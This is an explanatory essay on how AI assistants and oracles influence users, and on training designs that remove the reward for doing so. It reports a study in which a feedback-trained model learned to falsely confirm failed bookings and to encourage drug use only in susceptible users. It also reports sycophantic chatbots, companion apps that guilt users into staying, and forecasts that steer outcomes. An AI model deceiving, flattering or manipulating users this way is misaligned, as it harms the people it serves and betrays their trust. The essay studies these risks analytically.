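The average effect of 0.06 in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) is equivalent to a difference of only about two percentage points. The effect disappeared in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. In one of these, researchers sent questionnaires about bowel cancer screening to about 20,000 people in Britain and found no evidence that this affected how many of them got screened. However, the average was 0.07 in the 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias, and Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably real but small.

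A designer therefore can't assume that asking the pension customer whether she plans to save more will lead her to do so. But the evidence doesn't rule out an effect either. The top of the range for the six preregistered trials, 0.04, would mean a difference of about 1.6 percentage points, similar to the average effect of a nudge in the American government trials. Results also varied across the six preregistered trials more than chance would explain, so some questions may encourage a behaviour while others discourage it.

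### Suggestive questions from a chatbot

A question can have a much larger effect if it contains a false assumption. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three quarters of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of these was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Everyone took a memory test afterwards and again a week later.

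| Before the memory test | False memories straight away | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Questions in an online survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| The same questions from a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| The same questions from a language model that also gave feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are the average share of the five false details that people accepted, counting even a hesitant yes. The language model's result is the best known, but it doesn't show the effect of questions alone, because the researchers had told the model to confirm the false details. When one person wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the model replied that this didn't match "the records we have". The person later reported seeing a tattoo.

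The survey and the scripted chatbot only asked questions, yet false memories were at least twice as common in those groups as among people who hadn't been questioned. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other, so there is little sign that a chat window made the questions more influential. A week later, the gap between these groups and the unquestioned group had narrowed, mainly because false memories nearly doubled in the unquestioned group. The memory test may have contributed to that increase, since it asked about details such as the tattoo.

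This is an early result from groups of only 50 people. The same laboratory's next experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), had 180 participants, and misleading chatbots again produced the most false memories. But those chatbots slipped false statements into a conversation instead of asking leading questions, so this was not a replication. The experiment also tested only immediate recall, as PsyPost notes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*.

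Questions without false assumptions can improve memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 adults witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third answered a chatbot's brief questions, a third answered a person's, and the rest answered none. In a full interview a week later, the people the chatbot had questioned correctly recalled 56.7 details on average, compared with 38.2 for those who had answered no questions. They didn't make significantly more errors. The chatbot had a large, beneficial influence on what they could later report, although it had told them nothing about the event.

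A system that writes its own questions may ask harmful ones. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) found that language models showed promise in getting children to talk about a mock event they had witnessed, but were weaker at formulating questions. It advises against letting them conduct such interviews alone. A company that wants to rule out suggestive questions would do better to have people write and check a fixed list.

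### Refusing to answer

An assistant that declines a question says nothing about the options, but the user still has to act, and the effect of the refusal depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Suppose the man asks which clinic is better and the assistant declines. If he then goes to clinic A, as he would have done without an assistant, the refusal has made no difference relative to having no assistant. Compared with an assistant that is right 80% of the time, however, the refusal changes the decisions of 44 of every 100 such men, and 20 fewer end up at the better clinic.

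A user who is refused advice about an operation may not do what he would have done without the system. He might search the web and pick the clinic that has paid for the top result, or take the refusal as a sign that the question is dangerous and put off the operation. If he gives up, he is left with the default. Similarly, a pension customer who is already in plan A will probably stay there, and someone who can't find out how to register to vote may miss the deadline. A refusal that refers users to a particular website avoids some of these problems, but it is also a recommendation.

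Selective refusals reveal information too. Suppose 20 of every 100 operations people ask about are risky, and an assistant declines to discuss half of the risky ones but only a tenth of the others. It then declines 18 of every 100 questions, 10 of them about risky operations. A user who knows this pattern and meets a refusal should raise his estimate of the chance that his operation is risky from 20% to 56%. To avoid this, the assistant would have to decline equally often whatever the true answer is, for example by refusing every question about operations.

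Real chatbots haven't always refused evenly across languages. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh tested three chatbots for *The Silence of the LLMs* (2023) and found that Google's Bard tended to refuse questions about Vladimir Putin when they were in Russian. People who asked in Russian therefore got less information about him than people who asked in other languages. The chatbots are now old, and the researchers recorded their answers but not what users did next. Direct evidence on what people do after a refusal seems scarce, for medical questions as well as political ones, so nobody can say with confidence how much refusals influence people or in which direction.

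### What an echo or a fixed form gives up

A system that repeats the user's message word for word may come closest to having no influence. It selects nothing, so it can't favour one topic as Rogers and ELIZA did, and a tester can check this by comparing each output with its input. Rogers disliked the caricature of his method as repeating the client's last words, and his actual replies show why, since an echo would only have repeated the weeping client's claim that he didn't care.

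A system that only repeats users' words may still influence them, because people may think differently about a worry once they have typed it and read it back. Most of that effect would also occur if they wrote in a notebook, so the system's additional influence is probably tiny. But it would offer almost nothing that people want from an assistant. For example, if a man typed that he didn't know which clinic to choose, the system would repeat his words without helping him decide.

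A fixed form, which asks everyone the same questions in the same order, can help a patient organise his thoughts before he sees a doctor, and it can't adapt its questions to sway him. But whoever wrote the form chose what he will think about, and that choice can affect him. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* cites randomised studies in which people who had completed a questionnaire about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who hadn't.

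A form cannot respond to what a patient writes. If he reports chest pain, the next question is still about his allergies. The company could add a rule to tell anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and it probably should, but the purpose of that rule would be to change what the patient does.

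## Training objectives that give no reward for influencing users

If an assistant is useful, its answers will change what people do. The company that builds it can still try to claim, more narrowly, that training does not reward the assistant for changing its users. Such a reward is usually unintentional. Researchers have a precise test for whether a design leaves room for one, and a training method that removes it.

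### Where the incentive comes from

Developers often score an assistant's answers by how users react, such as whether they click thumbs-up. Suppose the pension customer already leans towards plan B. Of every 100 customers like her, 60 click thumbs-up after a balanced answer, and 75 do after an answer that praises their instincts and makes them feel surer of themselves. Training on these clicks makes such praising answers more common, whether they gave good advice or only made customers overconfident.

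In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were other language models. Before this training, the model had behaved safely in almost all their tests. In one task, users asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

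In another task, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but 2% gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged harmful habits only in them. Because so few users were affected, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

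Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

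The researchers designed these tasks so that bad behaviour would earn good ratings, and no real people took part. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not that it commonly does so in commercial products.

### Flattery in real products

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Other companies' models flatter people too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who gave advice online and found that, on average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

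Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot took their side rated how right they had been 25% higher than the other group did, and their willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, 10% lower. They also thought the chatbot's answers were better and rated their chance of using it again 13% higher. Training that rewards either approval or return visits would therefore favour the chatbot that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

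Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that the conclusion that sycophancy is harmful depends on the baseline. In one experiment, the researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Outside the experiment, few people would take a quarrel to such a chatbot. Most would probably talk to a spouse or a friend, who might flatter them more than the sycophantic chatbot did. The 49% figure has a similar problem because it compares the models with strangers on the internet.

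Tappin is right that the study can't establish whether chatbots leave people worse off than they would otherwise be. But his objection matters less for the training incentive, because training compares an assistant's answer with other answers it could have given, not with a friend's advice. The study makes a limited comparison of this kind. People preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that condemned them, but they might have rated a tactful, balanced chatbot just as highly. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

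It is also unclear how much of the flattery comes from training on approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence for a link as mostly observational. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of their training. Developers typically train a model first on a huge body of text, then on example answers, and then on people's choices between pairs of answers. Across three tests of sycophancy, each model's score before the preference stage was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

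On a test of flattery in personal advice, for example, the model SmolLM3's score rose from 41% to 77% after training on example answers, then fell to 74% after preference training. People's approval may still have had an indirect effect if some of the example answers came from chatbots trained on people's ratings. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Shapira and Benade showed that whether preference training increases or decreases sycophancy depends on how the raters' comparisons are biased. Even so, these results suggest that a company could remove every reward for pleasing users and still have a sycophantic assistant.

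### When users say goodbye

Some companies care more about how long people stay than whether they approve. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a 2025 audit of apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. Researchers had a language model chat briefly with each app and then say goodbye. Five popular apps answered 37% of these farewells with an emotional tactic, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon or a hint about something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a mental health app, never did this in 200 conversations.

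The tactics worked in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Participants who received a plain goodbye sent another 0.23 messages on average, while those whose chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left sent another 3.6. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are not very good at noticing that the hint about missing out is manipulative.

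The audit can't show how the apps acquired these tactics. Their models may have learned them from fiction or from training that rewarded engagement, or the companies may have written them into the instructions. But if a company trains its app to keep people talking, the training will reinforce these tactics even when users don't benefit from staying.

### Drawing the incentive

A *causal influence diagram* is a map of how a system's decision can affect its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out which things a system has an incentive to change. A diagram has three kinds of node:

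- A *decision node* is something the system chooses, such as which article to recommend.
- A *utility node* is something that counts towards its reward, such as a click.
- A *chance node* is anything else that matters, such as the user's tastes.

An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the system has the information from the first node when it decides.

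Suppose the pension company's assistant also recommends one article a day, and the company rewards it for clicks. The customer's tastes affect what she clicks on, and what she sees today may affect both her tastes tomorrow and whether she comes back. If we treat the rule for choosing tomorrow's article as fixed, today's article is the only decision, and the diagram looks like this:

| Node | Kind | Arrows lead to |
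|---|---|---|
| Her tastes today | Chance | Today's article, today's click, her tastes tomorrow |
| Today's article | Decision | Today's click, her tastes tomorrow, whether she comes back |
| Her tastes tomorrow | Chance | Tomorrow's click |
| Whether she comes back | Chance | Tomorrow's click |
| Today's click | Utility | Nothing |
| Tomorrow's click | Utility | Nothing |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over a variable X exactly when a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Here one such path runs from today's article, through her tastes tomorrow, to tomorrow's click, so the assistant may have an incentive to change tomorrow's tastes. It can't have an incentive to change her tastes as they are today, because no directed path leads to them from the article, even though they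 affect its reward.

The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let k be what the system knows when it decides, and let U be its total reward. Let U(X_d) be the reward if X alone took the value it would have had after some decision d, while everything else stayed as it was. The system has an instrumental control incentive over X if

E[U(X_d) | k] ≠ E[U | k]

however the system chooses, provided that it chooses as well as possible. In the example, the assistant has the incentive if changing only the customer's tastes, as another article would have done, would change how many clicks it can expect.

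Here "admits" means that a path makes the incentive possible but does not prove that it exists, since an article might have no effect on her tastes. If there is no path, however, there can be no incentive, whatever the numbers are. An architectural guarantee needs this kind of fact, though it depends on the diagram being right. The criterion also does not measure how strong an incentive is.

Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove the path from users' opinions to the reward in a system that recommends posts. Developers first train a separate model to predict what a user would click on, given her original opinions. They then reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The posts may still change her opinions, but this no longer affects the reward. However, if the developers train the predictor on people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, its predictions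 may reflect that influence.

### Scoring an action as if preferences had not responded

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They first divide the situation into two parts. The *delicate* part contains things that are easy to damage on purpose and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example, because few people would trust a company to decide which beliefs its software should encourage. Everything else is the *robust* part. In the recommending assistant's diagram, the customer's tastes are delicate, but whether she comes back is robust, since it seems fair to earn her loyalty with a good service.

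Developers then choose a *default action* and score every other action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after the default. Let a be the action they are scoring, ā the default, and Z(a) the delicate part as it would develop after action a. The two ways of scoring are:

- Ordinary score: U(a, Z(a))
- Path-specific score: U(a, Z(ā))

Suppose the customer clicks on 50% of articles about saving and 40% of articles with share tips. Seeing share tips today would raise her click rate for them to 80% tomorrow, while seeing an article about saving would not change her tastes. She comes back tomorrow whichever she sees, and the default action is to show her the article about saving.

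| Today's article | Expected clicks today | Tomorrow, with her real tastes | Ordinary score | Tomorrow, with her default tastes | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share tips | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The ordinary score is higher for share tips, although the user likes them less than the article about saving, because they make her easier to please tomorrow. The path-specific score excludes this effect, so the article about saving scores higher. The diagram used for scoring omits the arrow from today's article to her tastes tomorrow but keeps the path through whether she comes back, so the assistant still has a reason to choose articles that she finds worth returning for. If coming back more often would change her later tastes, developers would also have to remove the arrow from returning to tastes.

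Developers have to estimate how her tastes would have developed after the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy policy, such as recommending articles at random. If this is too difficult, developers can use a simple rule for how tastes usually change, or assume that hers stay the same. The estimate must not depend on the action they are scoring, because that would restore the incentive to influence her.

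The default is another baseline, and the choice of default affects which articles the assistant picks. If the company chose its old click-maximizing recommender as the default, the new assistant would have no incentive to change the customer's tastes. But it would be trained as if those tastes were shifting towards share tips anyway, and it would choose articles to match.

### An experiment with simulated readers

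Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became a little more interested in whatever the recommender showed them, and those who clicked became more likely to return. The most successful recommenders periodically replaced the least successful. With ordinary scoring, this process favoured recommenders that attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable.

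The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, using path-specific scores to decide which recommenders survived. All three ways of estimating the default reduced drift in users' preferences, and simulating a random policy worked slightly better than the other two. The recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately as before, users' loyalty changed about as much, and training took less than 15% longer.

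Preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users grew more interested in anything they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they repeatedly showed people the same topics. An earlier method, which moves recommenders between groups of users so that they can't benefit from changes they caused, slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate in the long run and eventually led to more drift.

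The simulation is good evidence that the method removes one cause of drift with little downside. It can't show how much this would matter for real readers, because the researchers chose how quickly the simulated users' tastes would change.

### Side effects and stability

Farquhar and colleagues point out that a system trained this way may still shift preferences as a side effect. Suppose the pension customer starts out clicking on 60% of share tips and 50% of articles about saving. The assistant will now recommend share tips because she prefers them today, but her interest in them will still rise to 80%. If the next day's scoring starts from her changed tastes, small side effects can add up.

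Removing the incentive to influence users protects them only if their preferences are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare stable preferences to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. Stability is hard to prove, although a single example can show that something is unstable.

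Evidence on choice architecture gives some reason to doubt that removing the reward for influence would remove the influence. A lottery sets the order of candidates on Californian ballots, so nobody picks the order to help a candidate, yet being listed first still wins votes. The effect is on a single choice rather than a lasting preference, but an assistant's users also make single choices that matter, such as which pension plan to take.

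The method also requires developers to know effects that experiments usually can't measure, except when those effects extend over only one step. To score today's share tips exactly, developers would have to know what the customer would do later if she had seen the tips but her tastes had developed as if she hadn't. No experiment can put her in that position, but developers can calculate the answer in a simulation or estimate it by making further assumptions. A poor estimate still removes the incentive to influence her if it doesn't depend on the action being scored, but it may lead the assistant to recommend the wrong articles.

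For a conversational assistant, it is also hard to decide what to treat as delicate. Suppose developers reward an assistant when the man who needs an operation ends up at the better clinic. The assistant can earn that reward only by changing what he believes and then what he does. If the developers treat all his beliefs as delicate, they remove every path to the reward, and the assistant has no reason to tell him anything useful. They have to decide which influences to reward, and that decision is moral as well as technical.

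It is sometimes easy to specify what a user would believe without the system's influence. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the developers could have treated the user's belief about his booking as delicate and made an honest error message the default. They would then have scored each reply as if he knew that the booking had failed. A false confirmation would have earned no reward, because a user who knew the truth wouldn't have given it a thumbs-up. It is much harder to say how confident the pension customer should have been in plan B without the assistant's praise.

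### What a company could claim

This method supports only one of the three claims a company might make, the claim of no incentive, and only for the things developers treated as delicate. It doesn't support the claim of no effect, since even random recommendations changed the simulated users. It also doesn't prevent outside steering, because a firm that sells shares could still fill the web with articles that suit a customer's current tastes.

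The claim of no incentive also has to cover how a company chooses which version to release. In the simulation, the path-specific score decided which recommenders replaced the others. A company makes a similar choice when it tests two versions of its assistant and releases the one that brings more users back. If one version does better because it changes people's tastes, the company will tend to release it, even if training rewarded neither version for doing so. A company that makes this claim to its customers would therefore have to disclose how it chooses between versions, as well as how it trains them.

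## Question-answering systems built to be indifferent to their effects

A system that only makes forecasts, and is rewarded only for accuracy, can still have an incentive to influence people, because a forecast can come true as a result of people acting on it. AI researchers call a system that only answers questions an *oracle*, and some have tried to design one that gains nothing by causing what it forecasts.

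### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A *self-affecting prediction* changes the outcome it predicts because people react to it. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. If a well-known analyst says that a share will rise, readers may buy it and push up the price. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another one. Rain forecasts are not self-affecting, because people's reactions to them do not change whether it rains.

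*The Case for Scientist AI*, by the Montreal AI safety nonprofit LawZero, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to forecast the result. He can make sure he is right by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly.

Developers can reward forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest average score to an honest forecast. One such rule is −(F − q)², where F is the outcome and q is the forecast. If the forecast has no effect on the outcome, the average score is

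E[−(F − q)²] = −Var(F) − (E[F] − q)².

Var(F) measures how much the outcome varies around its average. The forecaster can't change it, so the best forecast is q = E[F], the average outcome it expects. But this argument fails if the forecast affects F, because the forecaster may score higher by publishing a figure that pulls the outcome towards itself.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove this motive by never rewarding an answer that anyone reads. Usually, people see the oracle's answer and it earns nothing, whatever happens next. In a few episodes, picked at random, the computer hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The oracle's expected reward is therefore

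P(hidden) · E[S(F, q) | hidden],

where S is the scoring rule. Since nobody reads q in the hidden episodes, it can't affect F there.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use scoring rules of the form S(F, q) = g(q) + (F − q) · g′(q), where g is any smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere. If the average outcome in hidden episodes is m, the average score is g(q) + (m − q) · g′(q), which is the height at m of the tangent to the curve at q. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at q, so the average score is highest when q = m. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the outcome to expect if nobody reads its answer. The chance that an answer is hidden affects the oracle's expected score, but not which answer scores highest.

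They illustrate this with fictional companies whose profits depend on what people expect. Suppose a firm would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. Once a forecast q is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6q, or 4.2 + 0.6q.

| Published forecast | Actual profit | Error in the forecast | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 too low | 0 |
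| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 too low | +1.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | +4.5 |

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would choose 10.5, the only figure that comes true when published. Publishing it would raise the firm's profit by 4.5. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence the profit and reports 6, but publishing that figure still raises the profit by 1.8. So removing the incentive for influence doesn't remove the influence. In this case, the oracle could avoid affecting the profit only by forecasting 3, which would be false, since the firm would earn 6 whether or not anyone read the forecast.

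Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 such firms, using only the hidden episodes. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. The formula implies that each profitable firm earned 30% more than the network had forecast.

Developers could also end up with a forecast of 10.5 without rewarding anything. Suppose the firm would earn 6 every year if nobody saw a forecast, and a simple program forecasts each year's profit by repeating the previous year's. It publishes 6, and the firm earns 7.8. It then publishes 7.8, and the firm earns 8.9. The next year's profit is 9.5, and both forecast and profit keep rising towards 10.5. The counterfactual oracle avoids this drift because it never learns from a year in which anyone read its forecast.

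The design works only for questions whose answers a computer can check in the hidden episodes. For example, the oracle can predict whether a treatment will work only if doctors still test the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. The design also requires that people not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which they read the second one's answer.

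The example of the man choosing between two clinics shows another difficulty. In hidden episodes, patients like him get no advice, so most go to clinic A. The oracle would see few results from clinic B, and the patients who went there might have had special reasons.

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the hidden episodes happen only inside the system's model of the world. People can then read every answer, but the system has to learn how they would behave if they saw a blank screen, without ever observing it. Holtman suggests that it could learn this from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question.

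Holtman also points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help them prevent what is predicted. When an oracle reports that a flood would drown 200 people if nobody read its forecast, the town will evacuate and prevent the deaths. In such cases, the only reason to use the counterfactual design is the influence it still has.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only pick an answer from a short list that its designers have checked. People read the answer, and the oracle earns its reward afterwards. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂(n) bits of information, which is one bit for two answers and ten bits for 1,024. The oracle cannot add flattery or a misleading argument, so this design removes most of the influence that comes from wording.

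Even a short message can have a large effect. The man needs only one bit, "A" or "B", to decide where to have his operation. The assistant that was right 80% of the time changed 44 of every 100 such decisions by naming a clinic. Short answers can also combine into a longer message, since 20 yes-or-no answers can form more than a million sequences. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want developers to settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question, so the oracle gains nothing by planning a series of answers.

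Because people read its answers, this oracle can also earn a reward for a self-fulfilling answer. Suppose it has to name the share that will rise most next week. Without its answer, share A would rise by 3%, B by 2% and C by 1%, and being named adds 1.5 percentage points. A comes first with 4.5% if the oracle names it, but B comes first with 3.5% if the oracle names B instead. Either answer earns the full reward, even though B would have come second if the oracle had given no answer.

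Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. A question about next week's rain qualifies. Many questions people ask an assistant, such as which restaurant will be most popular this summer, may not qualify.

### Marking who said what

The most detailed recent proposal is LawZero's Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first set out the plan, and two papers from 2026 develop it. The system's central component is a *predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05.

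The predictor would learn from much the same text as an ordinary language model, but LawZero would first mark who said what. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this *contextualization*. A sentence from a pension provider's leaflet, such as "Plan A is the safest choice", would become "The provider's 2026 leaflet stated that plan A is the safest choice", which is true even if plan A is not the safest. LawZero would present only measurements, proven results and the outputs of computer programs as plain facts.

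The predictor then has to explain why the provider made this claim, and one possible explanation is that it is true. Suppose the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. A provider that sells plan A might print it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false, so reading it in the leaflet raises the probability only to 53%. A regulator might say the same thing 90% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, so hearing it from the regulator raises the probability to 82%. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that even if people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the predictor would mainly learn more about the people making them.

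Contextualization is also meant to stop the predictor from learning manipulative behavior from its training text, which changing the rewards can't do. For example, the predictor is supposed to learn that people flatter each other without learning to flatter.

This may be hard in practice because, outside science and mathematics, nearly all the data would consist of things people said, with few plain facts. LawZero's answer is to make the predictor assign a probability to a claim every time it explains why somebody made it. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of such unobserved claims might drift. For example, "plan A is safe" might come to mean "advisers would call plan A safe", in which case the predictor would again be reporting opinions while appearing to report facts.

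### Keeping consequences out of training

The second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), uses the *Bayesian posterior* as the training target. This is the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from neutral assumptions and updating on all the data. For a statement y, the target is P(y | x, D), where x is what the question takes as given and D is the dataset. No computer can calculate this exactly for every statement, so training can only bring the predictor closer to it. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because an answer's effects play no part in determining it, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

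Training must also have *consequence invariance*, which means that it never rewards a system for what its outputs cause after people see them. This rules out learning from users' ratings or from the accuracy of published forecasts. It also rules out training the predictor to reduce the errors it expects to make after release, because the predictor could reduce them by planning to influence people. Developers also can't choose between two versions by seeing which does better in use.

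Bengio and colleagues also state the property mathematically, as a symmetry. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given the past, training must treat a predictor that brings about one the same as a predictor that brings about the other. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and the published forecast sets the odds. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of a step to the right, the actual chance is 70%, and the same holds for any figure from 25% to 75%.

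A predictor could announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of position 5, and 25% whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be correct, yet the marker would hover around 5. Rewarding accuracy alone can't prevent this steering, because an accurate predictor could move the marker almost anywhere.

A predictor with the required symmetry can't do this. If it announces 75% at position 3, it must announce 25% at position −3, so it can't pull the marker towards 5 from both positions. It could still pull the marker towards zero, because that pattern is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception and say that the symmetry is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour, so an outside inspector would probably have to examine how LawZero trained the predictor.

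### Choosing which forecast to publish

A predictor trained in this way still has to answer questions about outcomes that its answers affect. Bengio and colleagues would ask it how probable an outcome would be if the system published a particular answer. The *scaffold*, the ordinary program code around the predictor, then searches for an answer that would still be correct after publication.

For the firm in the earlier example, the same rule would give 10.5, while the counterfactual oracle gives 6. The higher answer has a larger effect, raising the profit by 4.5 instead of 1.8. The extra influence comes from a rule that makes published forecasts accurate, even though nothing in training rewards the predictor for helping the firm.

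Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. If customers read that their bank has a 2% chance of failing, they may leave their money there, making 2% accurate, but if they read 90%, they may rush to withdraw it, making 90% accurate. Accuracy therefore can't determine which figure to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for instance by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. Bengio and colleagues instead require an explicit rule that people can audit, and they allow the rule to select the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

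Most of the bank's customers would surely prefer the second approach. But whoever writes the rule is then in much the same position as Carolyn, the cafeteria manager, and has to justify the choice of forecast.

All of this requires the predictor to estimate accurately what would happen after answers that the system never gives. Fornasiere and colleagues write that accurately evaluating such counterfactual questions "remains an open problem". Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. This might teach the predictor that forecasts can have effects, but may not help it predict how a bank's customers would react to bad news. A poor estimate needn't give the predictor an incentive to influence anyone, but it could lead the system to publish a forecast whose effects nobody foresaw.

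### Withholding harmful answers

LawZero also uses the predictor as a *guardrail*, a check on each answer before release. Designers first specify a harmful event. The predictor estimates how likely this event is if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the risk by more than a set amount, the system withholds it. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

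The baseline here is silence, but silence, like any refusal, isn't always safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice and say that cases where it carries its own risks need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, a scale on which doubling a small risk adds about 0.7. Suppose each answer adds only 0.01, too little to trigger the guardrail. If these increases added together, 1,000 answers would add 10, enough to raise a risk of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the total risk from even a perfect predictor's answers would stay acceptable, or check this for each use.

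### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if nothing rewards influence, training might produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm above an acceptable limit. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training could increase this share within a group. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in 10,000.

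The theorem holds because the dangerous share in each group after training is at most C × R, so the overall share can't be higher. The theorem is only as reassuring as the reasons for thinking that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small by imagining a predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe harm to 100 users might require the predictor to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

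Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the result is so tiny because the calculation treats errors as independent, and errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If 1% of predictors failed to recognise flattery as harmful, and this led them to approve all 10,000 messages, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would tend to conflict with other things the predictor has to get right.

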